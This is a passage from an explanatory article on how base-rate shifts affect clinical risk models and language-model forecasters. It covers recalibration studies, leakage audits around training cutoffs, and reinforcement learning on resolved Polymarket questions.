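In January the test flags 50% of patients. The first equation gives q = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6, the correct rate, which the clinic has found without any test results. It can then put this rate into the correction formula for prior shift.

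The model has to distinguish the outcomes, but it doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. With 400 new patients, the flagged share has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 − 0.2, the difference between the flag rates for flu patients and others, doubles this to 5 points for the estimated flu rate. With a weaker test that flagged 30% of flu patients and 20% of the others, it would be more than 20 points. The constant 30% forecast flags nobody in either group, so the calculation would divide by zero. A model that has learned only the base rate gives the same output before and after a shift, so its outputs contain no information about the new rate.

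Lipton and colleagues also use the equation to test for shift. Under their assumptions, the outcome rates have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's outputs has changed, so a standard comparison of old and new outputs can detect the shift. They call the assumption about signs strong but reasonable for diagnosis. The method also requires that every outcome in the new data appeared in the training records.

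When the signs do change, the estimate can be badly wrong. If the January strain gives only 20% of its victims a fever, the test flags 20% of all patients whatever the flu rate is. The formula then gives a flu rate of zero, although 60% of patients have flu. The formula also fails when the model uses a cause of the disease instead of a symptom. In the exposure example, where the flu rate rose to 45%, it would give a rate of about 95%.

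The sepsis alerts have the same problem. An analyst who applied the method in March 2020 would have attributed the whole rise in alerts to sepsis, even if many of the patients had COVID-19 without sepsis. A small batch of confirmed diagnoses could reveal this error, so an estimate from the model's outputs is most useful as a provisional figure until the first outcomes come in.

### Changing the intercept, recalibrating or refitting

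A developer who finds a shift can repair the model in three main ways. Changing the intercept replaces L, the log-odds of the original forecast, with a + L. Recalibration replaces L with a + bL, where the slope b spreads the forecasts out or draws them together. Refitting re-estimates every weight. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of cancer prediction from blood samples, recommends the first two when the model still ranks patients well by risk, and refitting when the links between signs and outcome have changed substantially. Refitting can correct more kinds of error, but it needs data on many more outcomes.

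Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this trade-off in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They fitted a logistic model to a 2015 survey of US high school students, using 14 answers to identify those who had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied the model to surveys from 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Its ROC area stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but its forecasts were too high in every year except 2021. In 2017 they were too high by 21%. For each later survey, they repaired the model with a limited number of new outcomes and tested it on other students, repeating the trial 50 times. They counted a repair as close if the remaining intercept error was at most 0.10 and the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1.

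| Repair | Numbers to estimate | Effect on ranking | Close repairs with 1,000 new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | None | 76–88% |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | None if slope is positive | 66–84% |
| Refitting | Every weight | Can change it | 22–70% |

Refitting the model on only 250 new outcomes lowered its ROC area by about 0.04 compared with leaving it alone. A typical sample of that size contained 19 to 27 reported attempts, too few to estimate so many weights. With 2,000 outcomes, changing the intercept closely corrected the model in at least 92% of trials. In 2021 the old model was already well calibrated, and updating it mostly added noise. The study is a limited guide for hospitals because the students reported the signs and the outcome in the same questionnaire, and only 35% of those sampled in 2023 took part.

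Reported attempts were more common in 2023 than in 2015 (9.5% against 8.6%), yet the old model's forecasts were about 11% too high. More students reported the risk factors, which raised the forecasts by more than the actual rate rose. Correcting for prior shift, using only the change in the overall rate, would have raised the forecasts further. For the EuroSCORE, the same correction would have moved the forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. It is safer to set the new intercept by comparing forecasts with outcomes among recent patients.

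Other recent studies also support small updates. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) found that changing the intercept was a simple and fairly consistent way to adapt a lung disease model to later periods and other regions. A model built only from the newer data had acceptable calibration but varied more in some settings. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a monitored kidney-injury model that needed one refit and two recalibrations over six years. The monitored model was better calibrated than both the original and one refitted every year.

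Refitting is worthwhile when the model's ranking of patients has also worsened. Researchers collected new data on 22,381 patients in 43 countries for EuroSCORE II, which replaced the original. At the Dutch hospital, EuroSCORE II had an ROC area of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the old logistic version. The hospital's researchers concluded that the old version overestimated deaths and the new one underestimated them. The evidence that the new version underestimated deaths is weaker, because they compared a death rate of 2.4% with a median forecast of 1.6%. A few very ill patients with high forecasts would make the average forecast higher than the median.

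None of these repairs helps if the error comes from the hospital's data systems. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the outcome rate. A new intercept might hide such a fault, but the forecasts would be wrong again once someone fixed the data feed.

A model can also appear inaccurate because it was useful. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat the patients a model flags and prevent some of the deaths, its forecasts will turn out too high. Recalibrating the model to those outcomes lowers the forecasts for the kind of patients who benefited. If doctors then withhold treatment because the forecasts are lower, deaths could rise again.

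Even a prompt and complete refit only replaces one period's rate with another's. Ma and colleagues also refitted their model to each survey and applied it to the next. The 2021 version was fitted to the survey with the highest rate of reported attempts, 10.2%. Two years later, its forecasts were too high by about as much as those of the 2015 model.

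## Language models tested on events after their training data ends

Refitting a large language model costs far more than refitting a hospital's risk score, so people go on using one for months or years after its training data ends. Most of that data is used in pretraining, when developers adjust a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The training cutoff is, in principle, the date of the latest text in the collection. Researchers often compare a model's answers about events before and after this date, and treat a lower score on the later events as a sign that its answers about the earlier ones came from memory. But the score can also drop for other reasons, and a change in outcome rates can hide a drop.

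### Frequencies learned from text

Pretraining minimises log loss, which draws a language model towards the word frequencies of its training text, just as it draws a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes towards the base rate. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this effect in two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, to a fixed bias term. Both models add this term shortly before they compute word probabilities, much as a logistic regression adds an intercept. Removing it made common words less probable and rare words more probable. In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest it rose only to 0.17, so larger models seem to store word frequencies elsewhere too.

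A language model can learn both word frequencies and event rates from the same text, but its estimate of how often an event happens reflects how often people wrote about it. News articles cover bills that pass more than bills that fail quietly, so a model trained on news may overestimate a bill's chances even if the passage rate hasn't changed since its training data ended.

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of how quickly this knowledge goes out of date. It compared a model trained on articles up to September 2017 with one trained on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, testing both on other articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average log loss per word, was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection of articles. The gap widened month by month, and a model with 60% more parameters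 deteriorated just as fast. Predictions of names and numbers worsened most.

Lazaridou and colleagues also kept training the older model as new articles arrived. Updating only its bias terms, 198,000 of its 287 million parameters, gave 60% to 100% of the benefit of updating all of them. But on the two news collections, even a full update closed only about a fifth of the gap with the newer model.

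Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied models trained for specific tasks, including classifying US politicians as Republican or Democrat from their tweets. A version of GPT-2 trained on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

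The reversal can explain very little of the 43-point fall. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of Republican tweets and 85% of Democratic ones in both years. Reversing a two-to-one ratio of Republican to Democratic tweets lowers its F1 score, averaged over the parties, from 90.5 to 87.6. Most of the fall must therefore come from changes in what each party's politicians wrote, or in which politicians were writing. Another of the eight tasks, identifying an article's publisher, supports this reading. Luu and colleagues used equal numbers of articles from three news publishers in every period, so the frequencies could not change, yet performance fell faster than on any other task except party affiliation.

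### Memorised outcomes, missing facts and outdated frequencies

Suppose a model whose training data ends in late 2024 answers questions about whether central banks will cut interest rates. It may do well on 2024 meetings because its training text reported the decisions. It may do worse on 2026 meetings because it has no recent inflation figures, or because its forecasts still reflect how often banks cut rates in 2024. Only the last is the base-rate error seen in the mortgage and arrest models, and a single comparison of accuracy before and after the cutoff can't separate it from the other two.

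Giving a model the missing facts can show whether it did worse because it lacked them. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and models whose training data ended earlier were less accurate. For a different set of questions, from 2009, they supplied a news article containing the answer, and models trained up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 did equally well. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives a newer example of missing facts, in models that check whether citations are genuine. In four models, the share of real papers wrongly flagged rose by 35 to 62 percentage points for papers from 2024 and 2025.

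*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes Daily Oracle, the largest test of this kind on news events. Language models wrote 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question is about an event reported in its article but is worded as if the article had not yet appeared. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, answered 66.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly for 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024.

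Dai and colleagues instructed the question-writing model to produce one question answered "yes" and one answered "no" for each article, so a change in the overall yes rate can't explain the fall in scores on yes-or-no questions. Outdated rates for particular topics could still explain it. The researchers also counted refusals as errors, which lowered the scores. This is why Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on yes-or-no questions in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing.

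Dai and colleagues then gave the models the article behind each question. Accuracy approached 90%, so missing facts accounted for much of the difficulty, but most models still did worse on later articles. The researchers attribute this remaining decline to outdated representations of language, but the later questions may also have been harder. Every model's accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021, although their known cutoffs ranged from that month to July 2024. A change in the questions would affect all the models at once, but Dai and colleagues suggest instead that training data contains more text from before September 2021.

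Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text and scored each model on every year. To remove the effect of difficulty, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and testing, and it was larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. This isolates the effect of elapsed time but not its cause, because later text contains both new facts and new frequencies. Some of the change also came from data collection. In 2017, for example, the organisation that crawls the web for these collections began to cover many more sites.

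Scores can also drift over time when no cutoff is involved. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did better on later questions in a set drawn from news between 2007 and 2020, and worse on later papers in a test of predicting scientific citations. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier scores did.

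Some newer tests show no drop. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict how US households would answer surveys about spending, work and housing. The models did as well on data released after 16 February 2026, after most of their training cutoffs, as on earlier data. But each prompt included the household's recent history and current figures for growth, inflation and unemployment, so the models had most of the relevant facts. The later data also covered only a few months, and the rates at which households usually change their behaviour may not have shifted much in that time.

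An evaluator can isolate a model's lean towards one answer by asking each question in its original form and in an altered form with the opposite answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models this way. One model was right on 93% of the original questions and 9% of the altered ones, because it nearly always answered yes. An evaluator who used only the original questions would have thought it an excellent forecaster. GPT-4o leaned towards no, and was right on 19% of the original questions and 77% of the altered ones. After correction for the lean, the six models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

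### Measuring leakage

The easiest way to test forecasting on old events would be to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 201 of which resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after. The models' Brier scores were much better on the earlier questions, and telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48% of this advantage.

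Asking models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Models trained specifically to reason almost never referred to later events in their explanations, yet they kept a larger advantage on earlier questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067). An explanation that doesn't mention later events is therefore poor evidence that the forecast didn't draw on them. Training can suppress leakage more effectively, though not completely. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), a model trained to respect cutoff dates had leakage rates of at most 1% on question answering but 14–16% on Wikipedia text.

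The 52% that remained in the Metaculus test may not all be leakage, because the earlier and later questions could have differed in difficulty or in their yes rates. To address this, Li and colleagues tested two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that postdated both cutoffs. Question difficulty cannot explain the gap, since both models answered the same questions. But DeepSeek's training text also contained more ordinary background on late 2024, which would have helped even if the text had never mentioned an outcome.

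Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this background advantage "recency" and prove that no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish it from leakage. They also tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, the pattern that auditors usually read as leakage.

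It is also a mistake to treat a flat score as proof that a model never saw the material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers, and found no drop in scores after the cutoffs of the eight models they tested. When they instead had the models fill in missing words in the same papers' abstracts, scores mostly did fall after the cutoffs.

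Even partial leakage can improve a Brier score considerably. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the leak-free forecast and the actual outcome, with weight w on the outcome. This multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)², so the score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). If an event happened and the leak-free forecast was 30%, the leak-free score is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls to 0.1225, a 75% reduction.

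Measuring leakage therefore requires an outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two. If the exact cutoff is known, an auditor can look for a sudden worsening at that date, since the benefit of recent training data should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The auditor can also use a control model that has seen none of the outcomes but whose accuracy changes over time as the audited model's would without leakage. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's worsens by 0.02 over the same questions. The remaining 0.03 is the estimate of leakage, and adding it to 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.18 for the earlier questions.

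One test of these methods used two copies of a model trained on the same articles, except that one copy's articles included the outcomes of forecasting questions. The jump in scores at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Part of the excess came from a base rate. Because 83% of the included outcomes were "no", that copy had learned a general bias towards no, which did little harm to its scores on the earlier questions but worsened them on the later ones. An auditor who saw only the jump would have mistaken this effect for memorisation of particular answers.

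Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in matched tests of five others, but these tests could have missed leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Many of the differences that forecasting studies report are smaller than that.

### Replaying markets against a frozen archive

Models that search the web can also learn outcomes from reports written after the event. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by replacing the web with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. It replays resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and its search tool returns only posts written before a chosen moment, usually the day before the market closed. All nine models tested predate the questions, so neither their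 training nor their searches could reveal the outcomes. In a related design, *FutureSim* (2026) replays the news in date order to test how models revise their forecasts as reports arrive.

Hindcast tests each model on the same questions with and without the archive, so the difference in scores measures the value of recent information. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, with the largest gain for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped mainly when Reddit users had discussed the event in advance, and could make forecasts worse when they had only speculated.

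The result may somewhat overstate how much search helps. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where an automated check that knew the outcome had found strong evidence in the archive. A real forecaster can't select questions this way, because they don't know in advance which answers the available evidence will turn out to support.

Base rates also affect how to interpret the score of 0.179. Of the 3,427 resolved markets in the original pool, 83% ended in no, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.14. The researchers therefore chose a test set with 106 yes and 110 no outcomes, on which the best constant forecast scores 0.25. This prevents a model from improving its score by always leaning towards no. It also creates an artificial prior shift, which penalises a model whose forecasts correctly reflect that most Polymarket questions resolve no.

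### The comparison on 3,000 Polymarket questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) kept an uneven mix of outcomes and compared the models with the base-rate forecast instead. They took 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, about half from before the end of 2024 and half from 30 June 2025 onwards. Six models gave a probability for each question based only on its wording. These are the results for the later half.

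| Forecast | Brier score | Gain over base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Base rate | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

All four Claude models beat the base-rate forecast by a statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model was statistically indistinguishable from the base-rate forecast, and the smaller one was significantly worse. Even the smaller Qwen model would have shown some skill if it had been compared with a constant forecast of 50%.

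The reference score, p(1 − p), reveals the share p of questions that resolved yes. Setting it equal to 0.216 gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 4 × 0.216)) / 2 = 0.316

or its mirror image, 0.684. Since most Polymarket questions resolve no, the yes share was almost certainly about 32%. The same calculation for the earlier half, where p(1 − p) was 0.233, gives about 37%.

The reference uses the 32%, which nobody could have known in advance, but this gives it only a tiny advantage. A forecaster who had carried over the 37% from the earlier questions would have scored 0.216 + (0.37 − 0.316)², or about 0.219. The Claude models beat this more realistic reference by 0.027 to 0.036. If the yes share had moved by 20 points instead of five, the choice of reference would have changed the score by more than the whole difference between the models and the base rate.

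Opus may have become worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't after its training cutoff. Its resolution fell from 0.048 on the earlier questions to 0.034 on the later ones, although the error ranges overlap. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.207 to 0.193, because better calibration and a lower yes share more than offset the fall in resolution. Resolution could have fallen because the model had memorised some of the earlier outcomes, or because it lacked facts relevant to the later questions.

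Knowing how often particular kinds of question resolve yes could explain much of the Claude models' lead. A forecaster who knows only each topic's yes rate outscores one who always predicts the overall base rate, by a margin equal to the variance of the topic rates. For that margin to be 0.024 to 0.033, the rates would need a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points, as they would if half the questions had a yes rate of 15% and the other half 49%. Yes rates probably don't differ that much across the study's nine categories, because half of the later questions fall into a category called "other". But a question's wording often places it in a narrower class. If a question asks whether one named team will win a ten-team tournament, a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams can start from 10%.

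Li, Li and Cong report scores by category but not how often the questions in each category resolved yes, so how much topics contributed to the scores remains unknown. On weather questions, three of the Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.129, far better than their averages. Forecasting 15% for every weather question would do equally well if about 15% of them resolved yes.

The later questions were also not all new to every model. The study lists a January 2026 training cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, and about 480 of the 1,152 later questions that model answered had resolved before then. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5, so any memorised outcomes don't seem to have helped much. Opus 4.1 had the best score of all, on questions that all came after its March 2025 cutoff.

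None of the models could search for information, which put them at a disadvantage on questions that depend on recent events. The researchers also didn't compare the models' forecasts with the market's prices, so the results don't show how much better a well-informed forecaster could have done. The small margins over the base rate may not apply to stronger models released since, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and colleagues tested.

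## Language models rewarded for forecasting resolved questions

The models in that comparison had presumably learned about yes rates only indirectly, from text. Developers can also train a language model directly on outcomes through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers immediately, and a program can check forecasts similarly once the questions resolve. If the reward is based on the Brier score, a model can increase its reward just by learning how often questions resolve yes.

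### Training on 10,000 Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and used them in date order.

1. Choose a random forecast date between the question's opening and its scheduled close. Give the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
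2. Have the model write several answers, each ending in a probability p.
3. Reward each answer with −(p − y)², the negative of its Brier score, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An answer with no usable probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.
4. Compare each reward with a baseline, and adjust the model so that answers above the baseline become more likely.
5. Go on to the next question and never return to this one.

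The single pass matters because the model overfit severely on repeated passes, as it began to learn the outcomes themselves. A second experiment added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

The test used 1,265 questions, each with a forecast date after the last training question had resolved. Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose scheduled close had already passed when they collected the data. Without this rule, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 could enter the set only if it had resolved early. Questions like that usually resolve early because the event has happened, so including them would inflate the yes rate.

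| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on the larger set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and outcome frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten equal groups. The best of the trained models beat o1, which is probably ten to a hundred times larger, by a statistically significant margin, but it remained well behind the market.

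### How dividing by the spread produced extreme forecasts

Among other training methods, Turtel and colleagues tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which other researchers had developed for mathematics. GRPO subtracts a baseline, the average reward of the answers to the same question, from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards so that every question has a similar influence on the model.

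This division seriously harms forecasting. Suppose a kind of question resolves yes 20% of the time, and the model writes two answers, 10% and 20%. When the question resolves no, the rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, so the 10% answer is 0.015 above the average. When it resolves yes, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.64, so the 20% answer is 0.085 above the average. Over ten questions, eight of which resolve no, the 20% answer totals 2 × 0.085 − 8 × 0.015 = 0.05 above the average. Without the division, training therefore moves the model towards the correct rate.

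Dividing by the standard deviation turns each of these margins into exactly 1, so the 10% answer scores higher eight times and lower twice. The same arithmetic favours 5% over 10%, and 0% over 5%. When the answers are close together, the average push on the forecast without the division is proportional to q − p, where q is the true rate and p the current forecast, so it is zero when the forecast is right. With the division, the push is proportional to 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on the current forecast. It therefore keeps moving the forecast towards 100% if yes is more common than no, and towards 0% if no is more common.

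The results match this arithmetic. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One forecast gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote nonsense. For the larger experiment, the researchers added penalties for such text. They trained the models in the table with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide.

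### What the model may have learned

Training and the combining of seven forecasts per question together lowered the Brier score by 0.025. Several kinds of learning could have contributed. The simplest is learning to give a usable answer, since the evaluation scored a missing probability as 0.25. Combining forecasts may also have helped, although the model trained on 10,000 questions improved by 0.016 without it.

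The model could also have learned how often Polymarket questions resolve yes. Turtel and colleagues report neither the yes rate of their test set nor the score of a base-rate forecast. A base-rate forecast would have matched the best trained model's score of 0.190 if 25.5% of the questions had resolved yes. In the Polymarket sets behind Hindcast and the 3,000-question comparison, between 17% and about 37% of questions resolved yes. A base-rate forecast would do worse than the untrained model if the yes rate were about 37%, but would beat everything in the table, including the market, if it were 17%. A rate as low as 17% is unlikely because market prices should do better than a base-rate forecast, so the trained model probably beat that forecast by an unknown margin.

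The calibration errors suggest that the model learned more than one overall rate. If the gap between forecasts and outcomes were the same size in all ten groups, the reliability part of the Brier score would equal the square of the calibration error. The reliability part would then have fallen from about 0.008 to 0.004, and most of the improvement in the score would have come from resolution. A model can't raise resolution by learning one overall rate and shifting every forecast accordingly. This estimate is rough because uneven gaps would make the reliability part larger.

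Learning separate rates for different kinds of question raises resolution, even if the model ignores the news. For example, a model might learn that questions about whether a politician will say a particular word usually resolve no. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can predict outcomes from the wording alone. They trained a small language model from 2021 to guess outcomes without any news, using equal numbers of questions that resolved yes and no. It was right on 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. On the Manifold questions, a forecaster who said 59% when that model guessed yes and 41% when it guessed no would score only 0.008 better than one who always said 50%. This is about a third of the gain from training, but a 14-billion-parameter model could learn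 finer patterns, and the wording of Polymarket questions may be more predictive.

A base rate learned in training would still have worked on the test if the rate had not changed. The paper gives no dates, but it appeared in May 2025 and its examples include questions about early 2025, so the test probably followed training within months. The published numbers therefore can't show whether the model used the headlines better or had learned how often each kind of question recently resolved yes.

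Better calibration doesn't prove that a model has gained skill, because base-rate forecasts are often very well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster has a worse calibration error, because one in five favourites won instead of one in ten, but a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

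Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each question, the model bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to its forecast, paying an extra cent to cover costs. Its bets cost $433 and made a $52 profit, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

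Profit is better evidence of useful knowledge than the Brier score, because a base rate that traders already know should not make money. But the researchers simulated bets only for language models. A rule that always bet on no might also have made a profit if traders overpriced yes. Even the untrained model made money, so these prices may have been easy to beat. The average bet cost 34 cents, so the model mostly backed the side that traders considered less likely. A forecaster who stayed close to a base rate would often do the same, because their forecasts would be less extreme than the prices.

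### Two later systems and the 50% forecast

Later work found similar gains with other models and questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that an automated system had generated from news articles. The reward was the log score, the negative of log loss. They tested the model on another 500 generated questions and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

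Before training, the model scored 0.243 on the generated questions and 0.247 on the Metaculus ones, barely better than always saying 50%. After training, it scored 0.198 and 0.179, better than an untrained model with seven times as many parameters. A constant forecast would have done equally well if 27% of the generated questions and 23% of the Metaculus ones had resolved yes, but again there is no base-rate forecast to compare these scores with.

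Calibration seems to explain more of the gain here than in the 2025 experiment. The calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on the generated questions and from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus ones. By the same rough calculation, these reductions account for a little over half of the improvement in each Brier score. A model would show this pattern if it had been about 20 points too inclined towards yes and then learned the overall yes rate, or if it had merely become less overconfident. The improvement on Metaculus questions shows that the model had not just adapted to how its training questions were worded, but a general lean towards no would also help on both sets if most of their questions resolved no.

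In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a 35-billion-parameter model search the web during training, so that the reward could also shape how it gathered evidence. Filters removed pages from after the forecast date, and the model could not see market prices. After one pass through 2,113 Polymarket questions, it scored 0.254 on the test, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.273 and 0.286 for the other three leading models.

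On the full test set of 265 questions, all five models did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Declined questions also scored 0.25, so a model that declined every question would have ranked first. On a harder subset of 104 questions, where market prices were between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274 and Opus scored 0.281.

The test was unusually difficult because Afifi and colleagues excluded questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. Market prices still scored 0.189, so useful information was available. The models may also have had some ability to rank the questions by likelihood, hidden by their poor calibration. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions answered from 79% to nearly 100%. In another experiment, without search, the calibration error still fell from 0.170 to 0.103, so much of the improvement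 probably didn't depend on better searching.

### Rewards from market prices and graded reasoning

A single outcome is a noisy reward because a model that correctly gives an event a 10% chance still gets a heavy penalty if the event happens. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate policies under some training setups. A model with such a policy forecasts the usual rate of yes outcomes and makes little use of the evidence. They cite no experiment that measured this effect.

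The clearest example of a model settling on a constant forecast is in Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. This would be the base-rate forecast if half the questions had resolved yes, but Levy attributes it to noise in the outcomes. Levy also divided rewards by their spread, so that division doesn't always lead to extreme forecasts. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that doing so weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

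Levy tested the effect of noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. When the reward measured how close the model came to the correct answer, it got about 75% of problems right after 512 examples. In another version, Levy treated the correct answer as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or no at random, and rewarded the model according to the draw. Accuracy averaged 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for using the right format. Outcome rewards therefore did not improve on format rewards with so few examples, but they might still work with the 10,000 or more that Turtel and colleagues used.

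Levy solved this by rewarding models for matching the current market price, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The measure was cross-entropy, which is log loss with the market price in place of the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62, while the trained models averaged between 0.31 and 0.42 depending on their size, though larger ones did no better. Levy concludes that the short news summaries in the prompts limited all the models equally.

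The scores would plateau in the same way if the models all tended to give low probabilities. A constant forecast equal to the average market price would score 0.42 if that average were 15%, and 0.33 if it were 10%. Levy compares the models with Sonnet, not with a constant, so readers can't tell from the scores how much the models learned about individual questions. Market prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model can learn their base rate too. Xu and colleagues add that prices can reflect thin trading and traders copying one another.

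Another approach removes outcomes from the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 research runs by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions. Runs with reasoning errors produced correct predictions about as often as runs without them. The researchers therefore had a second language model grade each stage of a run against a rubric covering the searches, the evidence and the reasons for each probability. They did not show the grader how the question resolved.

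On 126 Polymarket questions, the resulting 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.147, against 0.134 for the market. Most of the improvement came before the rubric reward was added. The original model scored 0.221. A new way of organising its research notes brought this to 0.193, further training on examples of such research brought it to 0.162, and the rubric reward supplied the last 0.015. Chai and colleagues report a score of 0.356 for random guessing, which is much easier to beat than always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting 18% would have matched the trained model if 18% of the questions had resolved yes.

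A reward that ignores outcomes can't directly teach a model how often questions resolved yes during the training period, but it also can't correct an outdated rate that the model already holds. A grader who doesn't know the outcomes may give full marks to a careful argument based on a rate that used to be right.

### Stating the base rate openly

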